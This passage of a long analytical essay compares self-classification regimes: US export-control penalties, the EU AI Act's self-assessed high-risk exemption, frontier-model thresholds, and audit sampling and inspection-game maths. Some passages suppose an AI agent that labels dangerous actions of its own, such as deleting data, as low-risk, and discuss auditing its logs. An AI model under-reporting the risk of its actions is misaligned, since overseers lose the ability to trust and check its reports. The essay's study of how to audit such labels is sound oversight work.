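The maximum civil penalty, according to BIS's *Penalties* page, is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed amount is greater for transactions below about $187,000, so an exporter who mislabels a $50,000 shipment could owe more than seven times its value, compared with at most twice the value for a $10 million shipment. The Bureau can also ban a firm from exporting, and other companies may not take part in exports with a banned firm. The threat of a ban may matter more than the fine to a company that depends on foreign sales.

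One misclassification can produce several violations. BIS's penalty guidance gives the example of an exporter who misclassifies an item by accident. The exporter commits three violations by shipping without the required licence, stating the wrong control number in the export filing, and stating in the same filing that no licence is needed. BIS says it generally charges only the most serious violation per transaction when a case settles early.

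The guidance then lists what makes a penalty heavier or lighter. Wilfulness, recklessness, concealment, ignored warning signs, management involvement and harm to national security count against a firm. Prompt correction and exceptional cooperation count in its favour, as does showing that the Bureau would probably have granted a licence if the firm had applied. A compliance programme can count either way, depending on its quality. The Bureau calls a case egregious and uses a higher penalty scale if the case is serious enough on these factors, especially wilfulness, awareness and harm.

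In September 2024 the Bureau changed its base penalties. Its earlier guidance had capped penalties for non-egregious violations at amounts a large exporter would hardly notice. The table compares the old base penalty per violation with the one in BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024).

| Type of case | Before September 2024 | Since September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-egregious, self-disclosed | Half the transaction value, at most $125,000 | Up to half the transaction value |
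| Non-egregious, not self-disclosed | Amount from a fixed schedule, at most $250,000 | Up to the full transaction value |
| Egregious, self-disclosed | Up to half the statutory maximum | Unchanged |
| Egregious, not self-disclosed | Up to the statutory maximum | Unchanged |

For a self-disclosed, non-egregious violation on a $100 million sale, the ceiling on the starting figure for the penalty rose from $125,000 to $50 million. Bosch's $36 million penalty was half the value of its exports to Huawei. Under the old cap, the starting figure for its 109 violations would have been at most about $13.6 million.

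The Bureau also dropped its fixed penalty discounts, such as up to 25% off for a first violation, because firms had come to regard them as entitlements. Officials now weigh all the factors together, which lets them fit the penalty to the case but makes penalties harder to predict. A compliance officer who wants money for more staff may therefore find it harder to persuade the board.

### Credit for confessing

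Self-disclosure halves the base penalty in both kinds of case. To qualify, the firm must tell the Bureau before any US agency has learned substantially the same information from another source and opened an inquiry. Senior management must authorise the disclosure. The firm then normally has 180 days to deliver a full account, including any related violations it finds in the meantime.

The 2024 rule also created a fast track for minor violations, such as immaterial filing errors. Firms can describe these briefly and report them in quarterly batches, and the Bureau will generally close the matter within 60 days with a warning letter or no action. A firm that uncovered a significant violation and deliberately decided not to report it used to lose only the discount. Under the 2024 rule, the Bureau also counts that decision against the firm.

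This could discourage firms from looking for violations, because the new factor applies only to those they have uncovered. A company that never reviews its old EAR99 labels has nothing to conceal. The guidance partly closes this gap by making it relevant whether the firm should have known or arranged its business to avoid knowing. Both are much harder to prove than a decision to keep quiet that is recorded in a memo.

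The Bureau had announced most of these disclosure policies in memos from 2022 onwards. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports that in the 12 months after the Bureau introduced some of them, serious disclosures rose by 30% and industry tips about other firms rose by 20%. These increases are encouraging, but firms may also have disclosed more because they had committed more violations or because the rules had become harder to follow.

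Disclosing to the Bureau does not protect a firm from prosecution. Under a policy that the Justice Department revised in March 2026, prosecutors generally drop a case if the company discloses voluntarily, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, and if there are no aggravating circumstances. Rosenbaum and colleagues point out that a disclosure made only to the Bureau generally earns no credit from the Justice Department. Bosch disclosed to both, and prosecutors declined its case on condition that it gave up about $11.4 million in profits, part of which counted towards its civil penalty.

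A firm can disclose a violation too late to have its case dropped. Extreme Networks, an American company, had sold networking equipment to a Russian weapons manufacturer and disclosed the sales only when press coverage was imminent. According to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026), the company reached an agreement in October 2026 to pay about $976,000 and avoided prosecution, partly because it had investigated in good faith before the press took an interest.

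The law firm Troutman notes that the Bureau fined Exyte even though it disclosed its violations, and warns that companies may prefer to deal with violations internally if the government punishes disclosures more aggressively. Exyte paid a little over half the value of its goods. The statutory maximum was more than $5 million, so this was still a large discount. But a firm that keeps quiet may never pay anything, so even a large discount may not be enough reason to disclose.

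Officials want higher maximum fines. The Bureau's enforcement chief testified to Congress that current fines were too low to deter bad actors, and contrasted them with the roughly $1.2 million per violation available under the military export rules (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026). *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (Office of Congressman Keith Self, 2025) describes a House bill that would raise the civil maximum to $1.2 million or four times the transaction value. *Kennedy, Kim introduce bipartisan bill to strengthen penalties for illegal exports* (Office of Sen. John Kennedy) announces a Senate counterpart.

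CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that such legislation was still pending in September 2026, and that government training and outreach had slowed while penalties rose. This combination seems bad for honest exporters, because higher fines give a firm like Bosch a reason to hire more compliance staff, but someone still has to teach those staff what the rule means.

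### What the cases leave out

All of these cases were discovered, often because the firm disclosed the violation itself. Nobody knows how many mislabelled products left the country unnoticed, so the cases can't be used to calculate the share that was missed. They also aren't representative of the violations the Bureau knows about. In a letter to exporters from the mid-2010s, the Bureau's head of enforcement wrote that, on average, only 3% of self-disclosures over the previous several years had led to a civil penalty. Most ended in warning letters, typically for inadvertent or minor violations. Published settlements therefore overrepresent large, careless or dishonest exporters.

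Export control also lacks the second set of records that economists use to study customs fraud. Control numbers are unrelated to tariff codes, and a Chinese customs officer has no reason to record whether an American laser belongs under 6A005 or EAR99.

Researchers might still be able to use export filings to test for motive. The correct control number depends on the product, while the need for a licence also depends on the destination. Exporters who are honestly confused about a type of laser should mislabel it EAR99 about as often on shipments to countries where it needs no licence as on shipments to China. If false labels were more common on shipments to China, that would suggest that exporters mislabel deliberately, or at least that they check less carefully when they dislike the likely answer. The test would first require someone to classify a random sample of the products independently,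 and I know of no published study that has done this.

A missed error is also harder to put right than in customs, where an authority that finds a wrong code years later can still bill the importer for the duty. Photonics paid more than six years after its lasers left for China, and the payment did not recover them. Under the regulations, a firm that realises a shipment has left without a licence should contact the Bureau at once if there is still time to stop delivery. Since 2024, it has needed only to notify the Bureau before bringing the goods home. But the buyer has to agree to return them and may already have taken them apart. Returning software or technical data may not help, because the buyer can keep a copy.

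## How does the law let AI developers classify their own systems?

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts AI systems into tiers according to what they are for. It bans a few uses, requires that people be told when they are dealing with some AI systems, and leaves most systems alone. Compliance is expensive in the high-risk tier, where the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, must manage risks, document the design and build in human oversight, among other duties. The provider also decides whether its own system belongs in that tier.

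A system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. It may be a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside safety assessment. Or its intended purpose may appear in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Under the European Commission's 2021 proposal, every system with a listed use was high-risk. The final Act added an exemption in Article 6(3), which providers apply to their own systems without needing approval.

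### The four grounds for exemption

A provider can claim the exemption on any one of four grounds. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of what each ground does and does not cover.

| Ground | Probably exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" for the decision |
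| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed report | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones, for a person to review | Inferring criteria from old decisions and proposing a new one |
| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

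Under the draft, providers don't need to assess separately whether a system is dangerous. They only have to match it to one of the four descriptions, much as an exporter matches a product to an entry on a control list. But providers are also meant to read the descriptions narrowly, and in light of a general condition that the system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Applying that condition requires some of the judgement that the descriptions were supposed to replace.

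A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. The person evaluated doesn't have to be the one the decision is about. In one of the draft's examples, a company uses software to check its hiring decisions for departures from past practice, and the software also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. This counts as profiling the recruiters, so the system stays high-risk.

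A provider also can't exempt its system from the high-risk tier by adding a human reviewer, because human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems.

### A recruitment tool goes through the test

Suppose a company sells software that reads 400 job applications, puts each applicant's qualifications into a table and scores each applicant out of 100. A recruiter makes every decision. The company markets the product as a preparatory aid and wants the exemption.

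1. Is the use listed? Yes. Annex III covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, whoever makes the final decision.
2. Does one of the grounds apply? Filling in the table is probably a narrow procedural task, but scoring is not, because a score is a judgement about the data. The scores aren't preparatory either. The European Commission treats a specific evaluation of a case as playing a decisive role in the decision. The other two grounds need a completed human assessment, and nobody has assessed these applicants yet.
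3. Does the system profile people? Yes. A score for suitability predicts how someone will perform at work, so the system would be high-risk even if step 2 had gone the other way.

If the company removes the scores, the software would only convert documents into a table, file them by vacancy and flag incomplete forms, and that version could well qualify.

The company might instead sell the table-builder and the scorer as two products and claim the exemption for the table-builder. The draft requires split systems to be assessed as a whole if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. It applies the same principle to AI agents that work through linked actions. One passage seems to deny the exemption to any component of an agentic system, while another keeps it for procedural functions that are genuinely separable. A provider of agent software could reasonably be unsure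 which passage applies to a harmless component that removes duplicate files.

Small features can be hard to place too. The stripped-down tool might also mark applicants for a nursing job who list no nursing registration. This looks like flagging an incomplete form, but the recruiter will probably reject everyone with a mark, including some who forgot to mention their registration. I would call that material influence on the outcome, but a provider with a product to ship might disagree.

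### Paperwork, reclassification and fines

A provider that claims the exemption must write down its assessment before the system goes on the market. Under the draft guidelines, the document should describe the intended purpose, explain why the use is listed, say which ground for exemption applies and why, and explain why the system doesn't profile anyone. The authorities can ask for the document at any time. The provider must also register the system in an EU database, which the European Commission encourages customers to check before they buy.

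National market surveillance authorities supervise these decisions. Under Article 80 of the Act, an authority with sufficient reason to think that an exempted system is high-risk must evaluate it. If the evaluation confirms this, the authority can require the provider to meet the high-risk requirements and take corrective action. A provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules can also be fined under Article 99. An honest mistake brings a fine only if the provider then fails to fix it. US export control is much harsher on honest mistakes because it imposes strict liability. The European approach seems fairer to startups that misunderstand the rules, but the authority must prove a motive, and its main evidence will often be a document that the provider wrote for the authority to read.

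For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms it is whichever is lower, so the fine can be smaller than the cost of complying. A study for the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, quoted in the appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, estimated that a 50-person company would spend €216,000 to €319,000 on compliance for one product in the first year. The maximum fine is less than €216,000 for a small firm with turnover below €7.2 million, and a startup with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €60,000. But the authority can still order the startup to comply, and losing customers during a forced redesign could hurt a young company far more than the fine.

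A different body, the European Commission's AI Office, supervises many of the best-known products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, gives the office exclusive responsibility for most systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The office can demand documents, inspect and seal premises, and order access to a system. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate.

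This oversight works best when providers admit that their system has a listed use. A provider that decides its system has no listed use doesn't have to write an assessment or register the system. An authority can still investigate, but it has no database entry to start from, a problem similar to the one FLIR's undervalued camera parts posed in export control. A provider of dubious recruitment software may therefore find it safer to describe the product as a general document assistant than to claim an exemption for it.

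### What the 2026 amendments changed

In November 2025, the Commission proposed scrapping the registration duty for exempted systems as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital rules. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that the proposal was rejected during negotiations. The European Union kept registration in the final regulation, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", and did not change the four grounds for exemption or the duty to document the assessment.

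It did shorten the registration form by deleting two items from Annex VIII: the list of member states where the system is available, and a short summary of why the provider considers the system exempt. The provider still has to name the ground it relies on, so an entry for the recruitment tool might state its purpose and the words "preparatory task". A rival company or a rejected applicant could see the claim but not the reasoning. They are the people most likely to notice a false label, so the loss of scrutiny from deleting the summary probably outweighs the reduction in paperwork.

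The amending regulation also narrowed the other route into the high-risk tier. An AI system used in a product solely for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Whether the system has a safety function depends on the purpose the provider gives it.

The amendment's largest change was to the timetable. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendment, which took effect six days earlier, delayed them until 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The stated reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Because the rules do not apply yet, there is no enforcement record, and nobody can say how often providers abuse the exemption.

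Systems already on the market on those dates do not have to meet the high-risk rules unless their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that releases its recruitment tool in November 2027 may therefore not need the exemption for some time, but it will have to judge which of its updates are significant.

### Doubtful cases and disclaimers

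The guidelines are still a draft, which the Commission published on 19 May 2026. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance-software company, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised to adopt the final text by the end of the year. The final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy still expects authorities to start from the guidelines, so a provider that departs from them will need good written reasons.

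A provider in doubt can ask a Commission service desk or a national authority. This is weaker than an advance ruling in customs, which binds the authority. The draft has no general rule placing doubtful systems in the higher tier. The instruction to read the exemption narrowly favours the higher tier, but it helps only a provider that already recognises its case as doubtful.

The draft is much firmer on disclaimers. Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the marketing promotes them. A system's intended purpose depends on everything the provider publishes about it, including advertisements, instructions and contracts. If those materials present a system as suitable for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of its purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable.

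Suppose a company sells a general office agent. Its terms forbid using the agent to select job applicants, but a video on its website shows the agent ranking CVs. Under the draft, the agent would be high-risk. If the company removes the video and clearly excludes recruitment in all its materials, a customer that adapts the agent for recruitment may take on the provider's duties instead.

This rule makes under-classification harder to hide, because advertisements are public and tend to promise a lot. It also shows that the Act and agent software use tiers differently. The Act classifies a whole system once, by its purpose, before it goes on sale. An agent that correctly falls outside the high-risk tier on that basis can still delete a customer's database, and its classification under the Act does not indicate that risk.

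### How far do classifiers agree?

The best-known evidence of ambiguity predates the exemption. *AI Act* (2023), by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, sorted 106 business systems into the tiers based on drafts of the law.

| Result | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |
| Possibly prohibited | 1 | 1% |

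The high-risk share could have been from 18% to 58%, depending on how the unclear cases were classified. Ambiguity varied a lot by field. Nine of the ten human-resources systems were clearly high-risk, while 13 of the 14 in marketing and sales were clearly low-risk. In accounting and finance, seven of ten were unclear. Common difficulties included deciding what counts as critical infrastructure and what makes something a safety component.

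The 40% figure measures how often outsiders with limited information could not decide on a classification, and it doesn't describe the current law. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* acknowledges that the analysis left out Article 6(3) and that thin descriptions of some systems contributed to the unclear results. A provider knows its own product better, but that knowledge doesn't settle what "safety component" means.

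The appliedAI Institute repeated the exercise with the final Act and 628 German AI startups. Its reviewers could not classify 69 of them. Of the other 559, they judged 142 (25%) to be high-risk, 147 (26%) to have only transparency duties and 270 (48%) to be low-risk. The institute concludes that the high-risk share is well above the Commission's 2021 estimate of 5% to 15%.

That comparison is fairly weak because the Commission was estimating the share of AI applications that are high-risk, while the institute counted a startup as high-risk if any of its applications was. The startups had 2,451 applications, or about four each. If 7% of applications were high-risk and spread at random, about 25% of startups would have at least one (1 − 0.93⁴). A startup's applications probably resemble each other, so the true share of applications that are high-risk is likely to be higher than 7%, but it could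 still fall within the Commission's range. The study also ignored the exemption, which would lower the count.

The study also includes a rough test of agreement between language models and human reviewers. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, classified each application from a description, and the majority label won. Two people then reviewed the labels. The majority label matched the final label for 501 of the 559 startups (89.6%). The models correctly labelled all 142 high-risk startups but wrongly labelled 55 of the other 417 (13%) as high-risk.

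The miss rate of zero may understate the models' errors, because the reviewers saw the models' labels before deciding. If the models called a high-risk system low-risk and the reviewers let it pass, the study counted the label as correct. The models' errors were almost all towards the high tier, which is more informative than the miss rate. The reviewers moved 49 startups from high-risk to low-risk. The models' labels had no financial consequences for them, but a provider interpreting the same ambiguous wording faces a six-figure compliance bill if it classifies its system as high-risk.

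Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied how people classify AI systems they work on. They built a web tool that turns the Act into a series of questions, and 78 employees of one very large company used it, 11 with researchers present and 67 alone. Of those who used it alone, 21 reported trouble with particular questions. Nine singled out the question of whether other EU product laws require an outside assessment, whose answer depends on 20 pieces of legislation.

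Some people in the observed sessions also considered how a system might be misused when asked about its intended purpose, which often led them to the wrong tier. Only half of those who gave feedback after these sessions felt confident using the tool without help. Yet when the 67 worked alone, just 9% clicked to find an expert's contact details. The study didn't measure how many final labels were right, but an employee who unknowingly misreads a question is, like an overconfident exporter, unlikely to ask for help.

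### Is self-assessment a good idea?

The main argument for self-classification is that nobody else is ready to do the work. The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because national authorities and the bodies that assess products were not in place. Requiring official approval for every exemption would have created a backlog before the officials had been hired, a problem the Commission knows from its years of reading competition notifications.

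The other argument for the exemption is cost. The median startup in the German study had raised between €1.4 million and €2.4 million, depending on its tier. A year of compliance for one high-risk product would take between 9% and 22% of that, based on the Commission study's estimate. Spending that much to regulate software that only detects duplicate files would be absurd, and the exemption is meant for such systems.

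The same figures show why a provider might stretch the exemption to a product that doesn't qualify. European Digital Rights and many other civil-society groups raised this concern in 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act. They argued that the exemption would let companies decide whether the law applied to them, and that careful companies would lose out to less scrupulous ones. They wanted to restore the Commission's original rule, which had no exemption.

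I think the groups were right about the incentive, but their remedy was too broad. The original rule would have covered both the duplicate detector and the applicant scorer, and providers would still have classified their own systems by deciding whether their use was on the list. Providers also check most high-risk systems themselves. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems may need an outside assessment. Honest labelling therefore depends on somebody examining the exempted systems, which the public database makes possible but does not guarantee.

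Some businesses may classify their systems as high-risk when in doubt. In 2023, appliedAI assumed that companies would do this to avoid legal trouble, and it reported that customers were already avoiding AI products that might turn out to be high-risk. Large firms with legal departments may well be this cautious. But a startup that needs customers to survive has a strong reason to call its product low-risk, and it has the least expertise to notice a mistake.

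### When the model itself may be dangerous

The Act has a separate tier for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. These developers must test for severe dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in this tier if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the criteria or of learning that it will.

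A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the model stays in the higher tier if the Commission decides the argument is poorly supported. The provider of a recruitment tool, by contrast, keeps its exemption until an authority objects. The stricter procedure is practical for frontier models because there are few of them, whereas there are many thousands of ordinary AI products. The threshold is also easier to check than a phrase like "preparatory task", because a developer can estimate the number of operations from its hardware and training time.

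But computing power is only a proxy for danger, because a well-trained model below the threshold could be more dangerous than a poorly trained one above it. The Act therefore also covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, regardless of how much computing power their training used. The developer will usually be the first to know whether its model qualifies, because it can test the model months before anyone outside the company has access.

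Developers have even more freedom under their own safety policies. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for biological, cyber and other dangerous capabilities. An internal group advises on whether a model has reached a threshold, and the company's leaders decide. The company writes the definitions, runs the tests and interprets the results, whereas an importer classifies its goods under tariff codes set by the government.

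Test results are often hard to interpret. A developer can't ethically let a novice try to build a biological weapon with its model's help, so it uses quizzes, simulated tasks and expert opinion instead. It may then be unable to show either that the model has crossed the threshold or that it hasn't. A developer that is as cautious about unknown risks as OpenHands will treat the uncertain model as dangerous and add safeguards before release, even though this delays it in a race with its competitors.

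## How many labels must be checked, and which ones?

To find under-classified cases, an auditor has to check low labels, nearly all of which are correct. In the earlier example, an agent labelled 9,722 of its 10,000 actions low, and only 20 of those 9,722 were dangerous.

### Finding the first error

Suppose a share *p* of the low labels are wrong, and an auditor picks *n* of them at random. Each pick has a 1 − *p* chance of being a correct label, so the chance of picking only correct ones is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, this has to be 5% or less:

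(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The last step works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The auditor needs about 300 checks if one label in 100 is wrong, and about 3,000 if one in 1,000 is wrong.

For the agent, *p* is 20/9,722, or about 0.2%, and the formula gives roughly 1,460 checks. The true number is a little lower because an auditor wouldn't check the same action twice. Each correct label removed from the pile makes the next pick slightly more likely to be an error, so the chance of missing all 20 is a product of *n* shrinking fractions:

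(9,702/9,722) × (9,701/9,721) × (9,700/9,720) × …

The product falls to 5% after about 1,350 checks, or 14% of the low labels. The number of checks needed would hardly change if there were many more labels. An operator with 972,200 low labels, 2,000 of them wrong, would need about 1,450.

This sample gives the auditor a good chance of finding at least one error, but on average it would contain only about three of the 20, leaving 17 undiscovered. It would also give only a rough idea of the total. If the auditor found three, the best estimate would be 22 dangerous actions among the low labels, but the 95% range would run from about 5 to about 60. Since the agent correctly flagged 80 others, its miss rate could be anywhere from 6% to 43%.

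Even so, the auditor could easily use the sample to distinguish this agent from one that had missed 200 dangerous actions. With the second agent, the auditor would find about 28 errors in the same 1,350 checks instead of three, and would probably find the first within 150.

### When the sample is clean

An auditor who finds no errors in *n* checks can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. If the rate were higher than that, the chance of finding no errors would be less than 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

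Suppose an operator checks 300 of the agent's low labels and finds that all are correct. The error rate among low labels could still be as high as 1%, which would mean about 97 dangerous actions were labeled low. The agent flagged 80 others, so it could have missed up to 55% of the dangerous actions.

Auditors can do better with a stratified sample that checks a larger share of the actions where a wrong label would do the most harm. Suppose 722 of the low-labelled actions delete data, spend money, change permissions or contact outsiders, and that these include 15 of the 20 dangerous ones. An auditor with time for 1,350 checks could check all 722 and a random 628 of the other 9,000. This would find all 15 dangerous actions in the first group, while a plain random sample of 1,350 would find about three of the 20.

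The auditor can still estimate the total by weighting the results. Each checked action in the second group represents about 14 actions, so an error there counts as 14. The estimate for that group is less precise, however. Even if all 628 checked labels are correct, the group could still contain about 40 dangerous actions, though mostly of kinds that do less damage. The auditor also has to define the groups by something other than the agent's label, such as the type of command or the systems it can reach, because every action in the pile has the same label.

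### Chance and suspicion

Targeted audits find far more errors per check than random ones, but they don't give a fair estimate of the overall error rate. The Canadian border agency's audits of suspected importers have this limitation, and so does an operator's review that covers only the agent actions that look odd.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses both methods. According to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, the IRS has audited a random sample of individual tax returns, stratified by characteristics such as income and self-employment, since tax year 2001. Since 2019 it has also used AI models to score returns for risk. For tax year 2021, it selected 1,500 returns by a method that gave every return some chance of being chosen, and another 2,500 because an audit seemed likely to change the tax owed by a lot.

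The two kinds of audit depend on each other. The IRS uses results from its research audits to update the models that choose targets for ordinary audits. If it trained those models only on targeted audits, they would learn only about tricks examiners already suspected. Similarly, a reviewer who searches an agent's log for the word "delete" will miss an agent emptying database tables with the command "truncate". A random sample might include one of those commands, and the reviewer could then add "truncate" to the search.

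The formula gives a sensible starting point for dividing checks between random and targeted ones, though no single split suits every scheme. The operator chooses the lowest error rate *p* worth detecting, sets aside about 3/*p* random checks, and uses the rest of the budget to check suspicious cases.

Random audits are easy to cut because most find nothing dramatic. The IRS sample shrank from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to about 4,000 for most recent years. The number of sampled returns claiming a major tax credit for low earners fell from more than 2,500 to fewer than 500. Officials told GAO that the smaller sample would make their estimates less certain, and they are looking for ways to add data from ordinary audits. But ordinary audits over-represent suspicious returns, so analysts would have to correct for how examiners chose the returns.

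### Billing for entries that nobody opened

If U.S. customs auditors find underpaid duty in a sample of 200 entries, they can also bill the importer for the 9,800 they never opened. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *CBP Audit Procedures; Use of Sampling Methods and Offsetting of Overpayments* (2011) lets them apply the results of a sample to every transaction within the period and scope of the audit, which is called projection. They may sample when a full review is impossible or impractical, provided they prepare the plan by generally recognised methods and follow it. These provisions remain in eCFR's *Recordkeeping*, up to date in July 2026.

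Suppose the 200 sampled entries contain $4,000 of underpaid duty and $1,000 of overpaid duty. Each sampled entry represents 50 entries, so the projected totals are $200,000 underpaid and $50,000 overpaid. If the overpayments qualify, customs subtracts them and the importer owes $150,000 before any penalty. If customs decides that any underpayment was intentional, it does not subtract the overpayments and the importer owes the full $200,000.

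Nine commenters responded to the proposal. One argued that customs law required auditors to review every entry. The agency answered that the audit statute does not limit its methods. Another said that projection would be inaccurate because transactions differ, for example when the buyer and seller are related companies. The agency replied that its auditors would choose suitable techniques case by case. Stratified sampling would have been a better answer, since auditors can put sales between related companies in a separate group. A third commenter predicted higher costs from audits covering several years, but audits already covered several years, and sampling reduces the number of documents the importer has to find.

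Most of the commenters objected to a waiver that stops an importer that accepts the sampling plan from later challenging the plan or its method, except over arithmetical and clerical errors. Some thought it unfair to charge duty on unexamined entries while restricting the importer's right to object. The agency explained that the importer could still dispute what auditors found in the entries they did examine, including in court. That right is valuable under projection, because overturning a single $1,000 finding in the example would take $50,000 off the bill. The waiver prevents what the agency called "a protracted battle of sampling experts". After the comments, the agency added a requirement that a manager with authority to bind the company sign the waiver.

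Commenters also wanted the plan to bind the agency, but the agency refused because auditors may discover something that justifies looking further. An importer cannot defend a wrong code by pointing out that an earlier sampled audit covered the same period. This rule is convenient for the government, and it is also statistically sound because a sample provides very little information about any particular entry left out of it.

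Customs can safely explain its sampling plan before an audit because the importer filed the entries long before then. Audits are much less effective if the actor knows, when choosing the label, whether anyone will check it.

### When the actor can predict the audit

Game theorists call this problem an inspection game. Suppose an importer saves $1,000 by using a false label. If customs checks the shipment, the importer must pay the $1,000 plus a $4,000 fine. A check costs customs $100, and catching a false label is worth $2,000 to it.

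If customs never checks, the importer will lie. If the importer always lies, customs should always check, but then the importer will stop lying and the checks will waste money. Neither side can settle on a fixed choice, so in the game's equilibrium both act partly at random. If *q* is the share of shipments that customs checks, lying is profitable as long as

(1 − *q*) × $1,000 > *q* × $4,000

The two sides are equal when *q* is 20%. Customs breaks even on a check when 5% of labels are false, because 5% of $2,000 is $100. So in equilibrium, customs checks 20% of shipments and 5% of labels are false.

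The checks have to be unpredictable. If customs opened every fifth shipment in strict order, it would do the same amount of work, but the importer could safely mislabel the other four, raising the share of shipments with false labels from 5% to 80%.

The last 5% of false labels persist because customs has no reason to keep checking once lies become rare. If it could commit to checking 21% of shipments regardless of what it found, no one would gain by lying. A public agency with a shrinking budget may struggle to maintain that rate, but a computer program can do so easily. The program can also wait until the actor has chosen a label before randomly deciding whether to check it, so there is no schedule to discover.

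The required rate also depends on how much the actor gains by lying. With the same fine, a lie that saves $100 needs a check rate of about 2%, while one that saves $16,000 needs 80%. A good audit plan therefore checks at random within each class of goods, with higher rates where lying is more profitable.

### Checking past violators more often

Inspectors can also base their checks on each firm's record. Winston Harrington used this idea in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) to explain why most American firms seemed to obey pollution rules even though inspections were rare and fines small. In his model, the agency divides firms into two groups and moves them between the groups according to what inspectors find (Friesen, *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, 2001). The table gives invented numbers for a rule that costs each firm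 $1,000 a year to obey.

| Group | Yearly chance of inspection | Fine for a violation | Result of an inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | None | Violators move to the target group |
| Target | 20% | $2,000 | Compliant firms return to the ordinary group |

The expected fine in the target group is only $400 a year, so a firm looking one year ahead would break the rule. But a firm that keeps violating can never leave the group. If it discounts future costs by 5% a year, its expected fines have a present value of $8,000. Obeying the rule until an inspector releases it, then violating again in the ordinary group until caught, costs about $6,800. So the firm obeys while it is in the target group.

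Each firm spends a fifth of its time there, so 20% of firms comply in any year, and the agency inspects 8%. If it spread the same inspections evenly, the expected fine would be $160 and nobody would comply. Inspecting unevenly is useful because politics and practical considerations often limit fines (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006).

Friesen found a version that needs fewer inspections. Firms in the ordinary group violate anyway, so the agency learns nothing by inspecting them. It can instead move some of them into the target group at random and release them only after an inspection shows that they comply. With the numbers above, moving 5% of ordinary firms a year would give every firm the same incentives and cut inspections from 8% to 4%. This version doesn't work if the agency wants very high compliance or if obeying the rule is very expensive.

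Both versions get their savings by tolerating violations in the ordinary group. Friesen shows that targeting has no advantage if the goal is full compliance. A firm that always complies has no reason to fear the target group, so the inspections and fines in the ordinary group must deter violations on their own. Harrington's scheme is therefore a poor model for actions that could destroy a company's data, where even occasional under-classification is unacceptable.

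### Records that someone else keeps

A tax return resembles a self-classification in that the taxpayer makes the first claim and gains from a false one. Tax authorities have run the random audits that customs and export officials mostly lack. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analysed an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

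The audits found substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported, but almost none on income that a third party, such as an employer, had also reported to the authority. Past audits and threatening letters both led people to declare more of their self-reported income, so audits deter evasion. Neither had an effect on income with a third-party record, presumably because there was so little evasion to deter.

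American figures show the same pattern. GAO reports that in 2014–2016 taxpayers misreported about 1% of income covered by substantial third-party reporting and about 55% of income with little or no such reporting. CRFB's *IRS Estimates a $625 Billion Tax Gap* defines this measure as misreported income divided by the income people should have reported. The IRS adds that compliance is higher still when the payer also withholds the tax.

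Many of the taxpayers without third-party records are sole proprietors, such as plumbers and gig workers. In the 2014–2015 audits, 28% of them had reported their business income correctly. About 65% had reported too little, by an average of about $13,500, and 7.5% had reported too much, by an average of about $3,500. This imbalance suggests that some of the underreporting was deliberate, but GAO notes that the IRS can't clearly separate deliberate evasion from mistakes.

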